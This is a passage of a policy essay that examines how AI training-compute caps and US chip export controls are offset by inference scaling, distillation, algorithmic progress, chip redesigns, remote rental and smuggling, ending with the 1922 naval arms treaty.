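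The developer would learn less from these than you might expect from the number. Whitfill and Wu point out that some ideas need large experiments, which matters especially here because the cap prohibits the largest ones. A training method that works at 10^22 FLOP may fail at 10^26, and nobody could find out. But as long as the cap holds, the developer only needs methods that work at the cap, and it can test those directly.

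### Distillation and synthetic data

In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model, which is usually larger. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capability with 3 percent of the training compute. Savings vary widely. Pistillo and Villalobos cite one set of distilled models that needed 60 percent less compute than ordinary models of the same performance, and another model that needed one-fiftieth as much as its teacher. They estimate that distillation can reduce compute by a factor of up to about ten.

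These savings leave out the compute used to train the teacher. If a cap covers every training run, no teacher can exceed it, and distillation mostly produces versions of already permitted models that need less compute. A student can sometimes outperform its teacher, but that weakens the cap much less than an uncapped teacher would.

A teacher model can exceed the cap if it predates the rule, if someone outside the rule's reach trained it, or if the rule applies only to models on the market. The second case is part of the dispute over Chinese developers' use of American models. As an example of the third, Pistillo and Villalobos describe an "incognito" teacher that a company trains above the cap and never releases, while it sells a student below the cap. This would work only if regulators did not look at unreleased models.

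Models can also write training material for other models, which is useful when a developer has run out of good human text. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating this synthetic data with GPT-4o took about a quarter of the pre-training compute, an unusually high share. The EU counts this compute, but Biden's order did not.

Counting becomes harder when models also select the data or grade the answers. Kimi K2's developers had models generate entire practice environments, with tools, tasks and grading standards. The Epoch AI and Google DeepMind researchers also note that existing rules leave out the compute for reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, even though better scoring leads to better models.

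The main limit on synthetic data is quality. A developer can generate a million programs, run them and keep the ones that work. For essays, the developer needs another way to tell good from bad, such as having a model repeatedly edit and assess them, which uses more compute and is less reliable.

### Inference at deployment and during training

Ord distinguishes two uses of extra inference, which create different problems for training-based rules. A developer may use it at deployment, to give users better answers, or during training, to build a better model.

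Extra inference at deployment weakens the link between a model's training compute and what it can do. Ord suggests that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might match one trained with 10^27 if it used 10,000 times as much inference. An earlier version of his argument, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), gives a rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in inference is worth 0.7 orders of magnitude of pre-training. By that rule, 10,000 times as much inference is worth 2.8 orders of magnitude, close to the three in Ord's example.

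Ruiloba Portilla's results support the rate but cast doubt on the example, because scores tend to level off before a model can use that much inference. Ord acknowledges these plateaus but notes that developers are finding ways to delay them, and that OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model. Ruiloba Portilla also finds that on most of the tests, newer models can use more tokens before their scores stop rising.

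Extra inference during training could be more powerful, because the improvement carries over to the next model. The standard example is DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. DeepMind combined a model that suggested moves with a search that ran the model thousands of times. The combination chose better moves than the model alone. DeepMind then trained the model to predict those moves, added the search again and repeated the process. After 40 days, the model with search was far stronger than any human player. Even without the search, the final model played at a professional level.

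The general method is called iterated distillation and amplification. If it worked for language models, a developer could use inference to make lasting improvements to a model, round by round. Ord notes that this inference would count as training compute under the EU's AI Act and would push the total over the threshold. But the Act's duties apply only once a developer puts the model on the EU market, so a company could use a much better model internally without outsiders knowing. If a cap applies to single runs and each round counts as a separate run, every round can also stay below the cap while the improvements add up.

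Unlike Go, most of what people want from language models has no clear rules or undisputed winner. In October 2025 Ord wrote that no laboratory had yet been seen to use the method successfully on language models. Ruiloba Portilla considers the method the more serious of Ord's two concerns, because the conditions it needs are emerging. Models are getting smaller, and the cost of running a set of standard tests at a given level of performance fell by a median factor of 73 a year. Both trends would also occur if developers only wanted cheaper products, so they are weak evidence that anyone has made the method work.

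### Whether developers still need large runs

If these substitutes were good enough, leading developers could save a lot of money by giving up large training runs, but they don't seem to be doing so. Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that GPT-6 would need more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5, once OpenAI had learned to expand post-training. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits large investments in both pre-training and reinforcement learning for its September 2026 model.

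Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said 100,000 Nvidia GPUs trained Astra, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. This doesn't establish the size of the run, which also depends on how long the chips ran. If each chip managed 10^15 FLOP per second, 100,000 of them would reach 10^26 FLOP in 12 days and 10^27 in about four months. A forum commentator guesses in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* that the largest models of 2026 took about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, but no developer has confirmed such a number. Epoch AI's forecast looks right so far, though there isn't enough public evidence to be sure.

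Test results also support the case for large training runs. Ruiloba Portilla found that models trained with more compute scored higher at every inference budget. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* likewise describes a tradeoff between training and inference compute that holds only over a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude.

The best model at any given time will probably still come from a large training run. This is a good reason to use training compute to find the most capable models, and Ord and Ruiloba Portilla both conclude that thresholds remain useful. It is a weaker reason to cap training compute. A government that imposes a cap usually wants to stop anyone from reaching some level of capability, and a capped developer can reach that level without having the best model.

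With enough inference compute, a model trained under a cap of 10^24 FLOP might match a 10^25 FLOP model on science questions and a 10^27 FLOP model on problems whose answers are easy to check. The cap still limits performance, but the limit is higher than 10^24 FLOP of training alone would allow, and it varies by task. AI research includes both kinds of task. A computer can often check whether research code works, so a developer can generate thousands of attempts at writing it, but there is often no easy way to check a new training method.

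## Replacing compute with better algorithms and more research labour

Better algorithms let a developer get a more capable model from the largest training run that a cap allows. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, a term that usually includes better training data. Finding better algorithms takes research labour, human or automated, but it also takes compute for experiments, so a cap might slow algorithmic progress too.

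### The compute behind 36 innovations

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute past algorithmic innovations needed. Barnett, who works at MIRI, listed 36 pre-training innovations that went into Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 or their predecessors. He chose these two open models because their developers had described the training in detail. For each innovation, he used the original paper to estimate the total FLOP of its experiments and the combined speed of the chips that ran them.

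He then counted how many innovations various caps would have excluded. A cap on total FLOP equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have excluded only about half, as would a limit of eight H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. The experiments for the transformer, the design behind today's language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine. MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP per run is 25,000 times that amount.

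Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no FLOP. Some were faster ways of doing the same calculation, so researchers could check the results without training a whole model. Such innovations could still need many chips for a short time. The researchers behind ZeRO, a method for spreading training over many chips, used hardware about as fast as 50 H100s, so a limit on chips would have stopped them even though a limit on FLOP would not have.

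Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. His count supports a narrower claim, that many useful ideas took little compute to invent. He weights every innovation equally, so the half that a cap would have excluded could account for most of the progress or very little of it. The count also covers only published experiments, so it omits failed attempts and much of the later work that checked whether an idea still helped in larger models. On the other hand, researchers under a cap would probably run smaller experiments and give up on bad ideas sooner. Barnett left out closed models and post-training, which has become far more important since most of these papers appeared.

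The compute used to develop algorithmic innovations is also growing. Among innovations that needed more than a negligible amount, it grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continues, the median will reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028, and Barnett thinks a cap at that level might slow progress. But researchers with more chips tend to run bigger experiments, so part of the increase may reflect how much compute they had rather than how much they needed.

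### Why the elasticity estimates disagree

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how much extra labour could make up for missing experiments, which Barnett's catalogue doesn't show. They used the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is higher the more strongly compute per researcher rises when wages rise relative to the price of compute.

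They collected headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and estimates of training compute. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio one news report had given for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fits poorly with Epoch AI's estimate that most of OpenAI's compute that year went to experiments.

The baseline version counts research compute in FLOP. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers, and companies used far more compute per employee. The resulting elasticity of substitution is 2.58, so in this version compute and labour substitute easily for each other.

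However, frontier models were also growing, so an experiment near their size needed more compute every year. The alternative version therefore divides a company's research compute by its training compute to measure how many near-frontier experiments it can run. Measured this way, experiments became more expensive relative to researchers, but companies did not replace them with labour. The estimated elasticity of substitution is −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

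I would trust neither number very far.

Research compute is always a third of training compute in the data, so the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the alternative estimate badly wrong. The baseline estimate is unstable, falling to 1.49 if the data start in 2020 and to 0.89 if compute prices are calculated differently. When the estimate is below 1, labour can no longer make up for an arbitrarily deep cut in compute, though Whitfill and Wu call the results of such checks qualitatively similar.

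Later work has not settled the question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, still lists experiments as a possible bottleneck. It recommends that AI companies publish how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and inference. Those figures would replace the weakest assumption in the 2025 estimates.

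Even if the alternative version is right, a cap on single runs might not hold research back much. Suppose a developer has 10^26 FLOP a year for experiments. If its frontier model also takes 10^26 FLOP, the developer can run one full-size experiment a year. If a cap limits every run to 10^24 FLOP, it can run 100. A cap on total compute wouldn't reduce the number of full-size experiments either, provided the developer shrank its final model in the same proportion.

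### How efficiency erodes a fixed cap

Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year. After t years, a training run at a cap of C FLOP produces a model that would have taken C × g^t FLOP when the cap began. After two years, a cap of 10^24 FLOP is equivalent to an initial cap of 9 × 10^24 FLOP if g is 3, or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP if g is 6.

A government that wanted to hold capability constant would have to divide the cap by g every year. At g = 6, a cap of 10^24 would have to fall to about 2.8 × 10^22 within two years. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Barnett points out that dangerous models would then also need fewer chips, so governments would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters. He thinks governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a dangerous model ever needed only a single consumer graphics card.

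Estimates of g vary widely. The usual figure of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers pre-training between 2012 and 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts the results of 38 benchmarks on one scale of capability. It uses three families of Llama models to estimate how much capability rises with compute, since models in a family share the same methods and data. It then attributes the rest of the improvement over time to better methods, which gives a g of about 6. But the three families separately give 4, 5 and 20, and the full range of uncertainty runs from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50.

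MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used a simpler method. For each of several scores on a benchmark index, it tracked the least training compute that had been enough to reach that score. This amount fell by a median factor of 16 per year and a weighted average factor of about 60. The paper estimated a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80 percent chance that the true value lay between 2 and 200.

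One of the scores implied a rate of 30,000 a year, which shows how much a few unusual models can distort the method. A critic discussing *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* on the forum LessWrong added that newer models may be better tuned to the benchmarks, and that reasoning models save training compute partly by using more inference. The critic agreed that a rate of 3 a year was too low for this kind of progress.

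Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) reviews these estimates and gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50.

| Estimate of g | Source | Worth of a 10^24 cap after two years | Years until it is worth 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 9 × 10^24 | 4.2 |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.6 |
| 10 | Epoch AI | 10^26 | 2.0 |
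| 16 | MIRI, median | 2.6 × 10^26 | 1.7 |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | 3.6 × 10^27 | 1.1 |

The right rate depends partly on whom the cap covers. MIRI measured how quickly developers catch up with a capability that others have already reached, often with a larger model. Developers who are catching up can learn from that model's outputs, and they know the capability is achievable. If a cap covers only one country, developers there can keep learning from larger models abroad, so MIRI's rates may apply. If it covers everyone, nobody trains larger models for others to learn from, so a lower rate is more likely.

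### Gains that depend on large training runs

The formula also assumes that better methods save the same proportion of compute in small and large runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing innovations from a small transformer and measuring how much more compute it then needed to predict text equally well. Most innovations reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Even with published estimates for untested improvements added, the total gain explained at small scale was less than 100-fold. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had estimated a 22,000-fold gain for the same period.

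The gap narrowed when Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design, at increasing scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They extended this trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. At that scale, they estimate that the move to transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352, the switch to the Chinchilla recipe by 3.7, and everything else they counted by 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a reduction of about 3,360 times, and the first two changes account for 88 percent of it in orders of magnitude. They conclude that limits on compute might substantially slow algorithmic progress.

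Even if developers invent nothing new, their advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year as they train larger transformers. A fixed cap would stop that growth, so further gains would have to come from new inventions. By these estimates, inventions after the transformer reduced the compute needed by at most a factor of 9.6 at the 2023 scale, or about 1.5 a year from 2017 to 2023. At that rate, after two years a cap of 10^24 FLOP would allow only what 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP allowed at the start.

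Another invention as important as the transformer could make the compute allowed under a cap several hundred times more effective at once. Barnett's catalogue suggests that a cap would not prevent someone from inventing it, since the original transformer experiments took so little compute. Recognising its value might be harder, as Gundlach and colleagues warn that such inventions can look modest in small experiments. That would matter under a cap at GPT-2's level, but much less under one of 10^24 FLOP, which allows large tests.

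The rate of 1.5 is probably too low, because it leaves out better data and all progress since 2023. It also relies on a long extrapolation, as Epoch AI notes that the experiments used at most about 10^18 FLOP. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress reduced the training compute needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 a year. This progress came after the invention of the transformer and was measured at a fixed, modest level of capability.

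Better data may explain much of the difference. Epoch AI points out that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. It considers better data a more likely reason than inventions that need scale. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. A developer under a compute cap could spend even more on data.

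*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also attributes progress at the frontier mainly to compute, which grew almost 5,000-fold while shared algorithmic improvements contributed a factor of 7.5. Technical progress had its largest effects below the frontier, where it reduced the compute needed to reach existing capabilities, which is what a developer under a cap would be trying to do. The compute needed for the same capability differed between developers by a factor of up to 61, so the same cap can constrain one company far less than another.

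For a cap that covers every developer, the evidence favours a g closer to 3 than to 60. Even with a g of 3, developers held to 10^24 FLOP could within two years get results that now take nearly ten times as much compute.

### Automated researchers

These rates come mostly from a period when people did nearly all the research. Once AI models can do it, the supply of research labour depends on chips. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the number of AI researchers equals inference compute times algorithmic efficiency, divided by the compute needed to run one researcher. If efficiency triples, the same chips can run three times as many AI researchers.

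Under a cap on total compute, AI researchers compete with experiments for chips. Take the earlier example of a cap that cuts compute to 0.1 and leaves labour at 1. Suppose the developer then moves a tenth of its remaining compute from experiments to AI researchers, and that this is enough to double its labour:

| Elasticity | Output with human researchers only | Output with AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
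| 2 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, automation makes things slightly worse, because experiments were already the scarcer input. At an elasticity of 2, automation recovers more than half of the lost output. The disagreement over the elasticity therefore matters even more once AI models can do research.

A cap on single training runs doesn't force this choice, since the developer keeps all its chips. The timing of such a cap matters more. Barnett notes in *The Closing Window* that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. If a model that can automate research already exists when the cap takes effect, its owner can keep using it to look for better algorithms. Restrictions on human researchers would then also achieve much less.

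Human labour, as well as compute, could be a bottleneck in AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better AI: each unit of compute does more research, and fewer tasks require a human. In its model, research tasks are complements, so any tasks that still need people limit overall progress. For example, a developer with a million AI researchers might still have to wait for a few people to decide which results to trust.

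Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress could keep accelerating without more human researchers or training compute, which is close to the position of a developer under a compute cap. They estimate that this would require each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of benchmark results, to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has added 9 percent since coding agents arrived, based on how much AI engineers say the tools help them, and they see evidence that this figure is rising.

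Below the 15 percent threshold, progress continues under fixed inputs but its growth rate falls, so a formula with a constant g overestimates how much a cap will erode in later years. Above the threshold, g would increase over time, and progress could outpace even a cap that the government lowered on a fixed schedule.

There is little sign of such an acceleration yet. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reviewed the evidence in August 2026. Given a similar amount of time, Anthropic's models had far outperformed two human researchers on an open problem in AI safety, and Anthropic's own tests put its Mythos models on a faster trend. But Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no recent speed-up in capability growth. Developers' compute was still growing during this period, so these measurements can't show how well automated research would do under a cap.

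## US export controls on AI chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. These controls are the closest any rule has come to a real test of limiting AI compute. Unlike a cap, they restrict what companies may sell rather than how much compute a Chinese developer may use. They also target only one group of countries, so Chinese developers can rent chips elsewhere and learn from more advanced American models. A cap on every developer would make both harder.

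### Chips redesigned around the limits

The first rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports for the US Commerce Department. It restricted a chip only if the chip reached both a performance of 4,800 and a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. Performance was measured as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second is exactly at the limit. The Bureau would refuse most applications to sell restricted chips to China. Its stated aim was to keep advanced computing away from China's military and its surveillance of citizens.

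A company could still sell China a chip of any performance if its connections were slow enough. Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for China by reducing the connection speed of its A100 and H100 to 400 gigabytes per second. On AI calculations, a single H800 was as fast as a single H100. The difference mattered when many chips worked together, because chips in a large training run constantly exchange results. Nvidia's specifications show what each redesign gave up:

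| Chip | Performance | Connection speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 3.35 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 3.35 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | 4.8 |

A year later the Bureau stopped using connection speed to decide which chips to restrict, as the National Law Review (2023) reported, so the limit of 4,800 now applied to the A800 and H800 too. The Bureau also introduced performance density, a chip's performance divided by its area in square millimetres. According to Mondaq, a chip with a performance of at least 1,600 was restricted if its density was at least 5.92. Without a density limit, buyers could have replaced one large restricted chip with several small ones.

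A second set of limits covered weaker chips. According to Export Compliance Daily, it applied to chips with a performance of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a performance of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell just outside both limits. Its performance of 2,368 was below the 2,400 in the first, and its density of about 2.9, based on an area of roughly 814 square millimetres, was below the 3.2 in the second.

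The new rule did not limit memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its own memory. To generate a token, a chip has to read the parameters the model uses from memory. If they take up 70 gigabytes, an H20 can read them 57 times a second and an H100 only 48 times, although the H100 calculates nearly seven times as fast. The H100 regains its advantage when a chip answers many requests at once, because it can then read the parameters once for all of them. The H20 was therefore a poor chip for training but a good one for some kinds of inference. Its strength at inference became more valuable in late 2024, when reasoning models began to write much longer answers.

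### Licences in 2025 and 2026

In December 2024, the US extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese companies need to build their own AI chips. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024) describes the aim as delaying China's advanced AI and hindering its chip industry. Nvidia could still sell China the H20, an AI chip with high-bandwidth memory already built in.

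In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to export to China the H20 and any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or connection speed. Nvidia warned investors that this could cost it up to $5.5 billion. By August the government had agreed to license the H20 in return for 15 percent of the revenue, but then Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying it.

In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms a month later. The Bureau now reviews applications case by case if the chip's performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Exporters must have an independent American laboratory test the chips, and Chinese buyers must screen anyone who uses them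 remotely.

The rule also limits quantity for the first time. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States, and exporters must certify that the sales won't delay American orders. This limit rises with American sales. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China.

The US government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules*. Deliveries seem to have been much smaller. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in its third quarter, which is about 80,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each. In November 2026, Nvidia announced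 that it had stopped these shipments but did not explain why.

### Chips rented abroad

A Chinese developer can train a model on rented chips outside China. As exporting advanced AI chips to China became harder, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of them, and data centres there rented out computing time to Chinese companies. The Bureau's 2023 rule required a licence for chips sent to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China. However, the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that the rule did not expressly mention renting.

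President Biden's administration tried to close such gaps with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences worldwide, with compliance due that May (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). Days before the deadline, President Trump's administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Reuters reports that for the next year and a half, data centres in countries such as Singapore could buy the chips without a licence and rent them to Chinese companies.

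*Chip-Exportkontrollen*, a December 2026 report from a German stock-market website, gives estimates by the Institute for Progress of how much China relies on computing power abroad. About 23 percent of China's AI compute was abroad. China was on course to have as much compute as 1.7 million H100s by the end of 2026 and to add the equivalent of another 1.3 million in 2027, about half of it through remote access. A calculation from the report suggests that a rule halving the remote part would reduce the 2027 addition by a quarter, to about 975,000.

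The Bureau issued such a rule in November 2026, and it took effect on the 19th, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. It also covers data centres anywhere that give Chinese companies access to a total performance of more than 12 million. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the total can include linked data centres, and that the rule applies to chips already installed if their use changes.

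Twelve million is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is tiny beside the largest American clusters but not negligible. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open models, trained its V3 model with 2.79 million H800 hours, which 750 chips of the same speed could supply in about five months.

The legal basis for the rule is uncertain. The Bureau previously advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export regulations. It had also asked Congress to extend its authority, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The Bureau now maintains that the 2023 rule always covered rented compute.

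In early December 2026 the new rule was in force. Data centres that already served Chinese companies had until mid-February 2027 to get a licence, and the Bureau was taking public comments until 19 January. The case-by-case policy for the H200 also remained, even though Nvidia had stopped shipping the chip. Congress was considering the Chip Security Act, which would require makers of advanced AI chips to verify where their chips are and report diversions.

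### What DeepSeek did with its H800s

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) is one of the most detailed public accounts of training a leading model on chips designed to comply with an export limit. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800 chips for less than two months. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the run cost $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Meta had used more than 11 times as much compute for Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier, and DeepSeek reported that V3 scored higher on most tests.

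Some of the engineering dealt with the H800's slow connections. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), DeepSeek's engineers explain that they avoided a common way of splitting a model's calculations between chips during training because it requires too much communication. They also limited each token's data to four servers and scheduled transfers to happen during calculations. This left fewer processing units for training, since 20 of the 132 on each chip handled communication, though an H100 cluster would also have needed some capacity for this.

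DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning to turn V3 into the reasoning model R1. According to its 2025 paper in *Nature*, the additional training took about 147,000 H800-hours, or $294,000. That is roughly 5 percent of the chip time for V3, well below the 20 percent that outside researchers had estimated.

DeepSeek would have wanted many of these savings even without export controls. American developers also build models that use only some of their parameters for each token, because such models are cheaper to run. V3 and R1 were also not a test of the later, stricter rules, because DeepSeek trained both on chips that Nvidia had designed for legal sale in China and that calculated as fast as an H100. The two models are good evidence that the 2022 rule restricted the wrong quantity, but weaker evidence that a developer can do without fast chips.

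### Domestic chips, smuggling and American models

Chinese companies can also buy chips from Huawei and other domestic makers. In June 2025 the head of the Bureau told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, though some outside estimates were higher. Washington approved nearly 900,000 American chips for Chinese companies over six months, which shows how large a gap domestic makers had to fill. *Chip-Exportkontrollen* reports that Huawei has since brought its next AI chip forward by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027, and that supply in China is still tight.

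Illegal imports are harder to measure. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people over an alleged scheme to divert $2.5 billion of American technology to China, including servers with Nvidia chips. Jensen Huang long maintained while he was Nvidia's chief executive that there was no evidence of smuggling, but in December 2026, after leaving the job, he told a Senate committee that it does happen.

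Distilling American models lets Chinese developers benefit from American compute without obtaining the chips. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of violating its terms by extracting more than 16 million exchanges from Claude. It attributed about 150,000 of these to DeepSeek. OpenAI has made similar accusations against DeepSeek. In its *Nature* paper, DeepSeek denied deliberately training on OpenAI's outputs but acknowledged that web pages in its data contained text generated by OpenAI's models.

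If the 16 million exchanges with Claude averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would total 32 billion tokens, or about 0.2 percent of the text used to train V3. Distillation on this scale could not replace the main training run, but it could be very useful afterwards. DeepSeek needed only about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, to turn several ordinary open models into reasoning models. The Institute for Progress recommends that the US government help companies stop distillation as well as close the gaps in chip controls. Chip controls alone would leave Chinese developers with distillation as a way to catch up.

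### The measured lag

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about 4 months behind the best models overall. In July the UK's AI Security Institute put the lag at 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. Chinese developers make most of the leading open models, so these figures are a reasonable but imperfect guide to China's position. Some Chinese models are closed, and American companies often use new models internally before the public can test them, which makes the real lag longer.

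Whether such a short lag means the controls failed depends on how far behind Chinese developers would be without them. Suppose the lag is 4 months, and the controls would have made it 12 months if nobody had found substitutes. If Chinese developers would have been level with American ones without the controls, substitution cancelled 8 of the 12 months, a displacement rate of 67 percent. If they would have been 4 months behind anyway, substitution cancelled the controls' whole effect.

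When the field moves fast, a developer with a severe shortage of compute can also be only months behind the leaders. Suppose that the compute used to train leading models grows fivefold a year and that better methods make each unit three times as effective, so the frontier moves as if compute grew 15-fold a year. A developer with the same methods but a tenth of the compute would then be about 10 months behind. If it were only 4 months behind, it would be performing as if it had 40 percent of the leaders' compute, so substitutes such as distillation would have made up a factor of four. Real growth rates may differ from these.

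### Better models and scarce chips

There is good evidence that the controls encouraged substitution. Nvidia twice redesigned its chips to fit the rules, DeepSeek adapted its training to the redesigned chips, and Chinese companies rented chips in countries where they could get them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) records that companies commenting on the 2022 rule had warned that foreign manufacturers would redesign their products to avoid American parts. A member of Congress passed on a similar warning that Chinese products would fill the gap.

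It's less clear how much of China's investment in its own chips is due to the controls. The Chinese government had been trying to reduce the country's dependence on foreign chips for years before 2022. It also discouraged purchases of the H20 when Washington was willing to allow them, which suggests it would have supported Huawei even without the controls. But the controls gave Chinese AI companies a stronger reason to buy from Huawei, because those companies could no longer count on getting American chips.

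DeepSeek's statements are the best evidence that the shortage is real. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. He estimated that Chinese developers needed up to four times as much compute as the best foreign developers to get the same result, because their methods and data were less efficient.

In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge to having used less training compute than the leading closed models. V3.2 also needed more tokens to match the quality of answers from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, so DeepSeek was compensating for some of the missing training with more inference, which also requires chips. When it released V4 in April 2026, DeepSeek said that a shortage of high-end compute severely limited its capacity to serve the larger version, V4-Pro. It expected to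 cut V4-Pro's price once new Huawei chips arrived later that year.

DeepSeek had little to gain from telling customers that it couldn't serve them, though a company may blame its suppliers for its own weaknesses. China's expected total compute also supports DeepSeek's account. The million Trainium 2 chips that run Claude are each about two thirds as fast as an H100. Together they provide about 40 percent as much compute as the Institute for Progress expected all of China to have at the end of 2026, and Anthropic uses many other chips.

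The evidence therefore fits high displacement for the quality of the best Chinese models and much lower displacement for the number of people those models can serve. Displacement for experiments is probably closer to the lower level, because developers need compute to discover their own methods, even though they can copy published ones without repeating every experiment behind them. *Chip-Exportkontrollen* cites a report that several Chinese laboratories are lengthening the time between releases from six months to a year or more. That report came less than three weeks after the November rule took effect, so it describes plans and can't show what the rule achieved.

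Delaying the best Chinese models would do more for the military aim of the 2022 rule than a shortage of chips for serving users does, because an army may need only a small fraction of the chips that a consumer service needs.

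## Arms limits: warships after 1922 and missiles after 1972

Rival states agreed to limit their own weapons in the naval treaties after the First World War and the missile agreements of the 1970s, whereas China never agreed to the American chip controls. Each time, the rivals limited one kind of weapon and then put more effort into another. It is harder to tell how much of that shift the limits caused.

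### The Washington Treaty

In February 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers) (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922). The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, a ratio of about 5:5:3:1.67:1.67. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. With a few exceptions, none of the five could start building a new one for ten years.

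Aircraft carriers had their own limits. Any other warship could weigh up to 10,000 tons and carry guns of up to 8 inches, but the treaty set no total for such ships, so a navy could have as many as its government would pay for. These ships included cruisers, fast ships that scouted for the battle fleet and protected or attacked merchant shipping.

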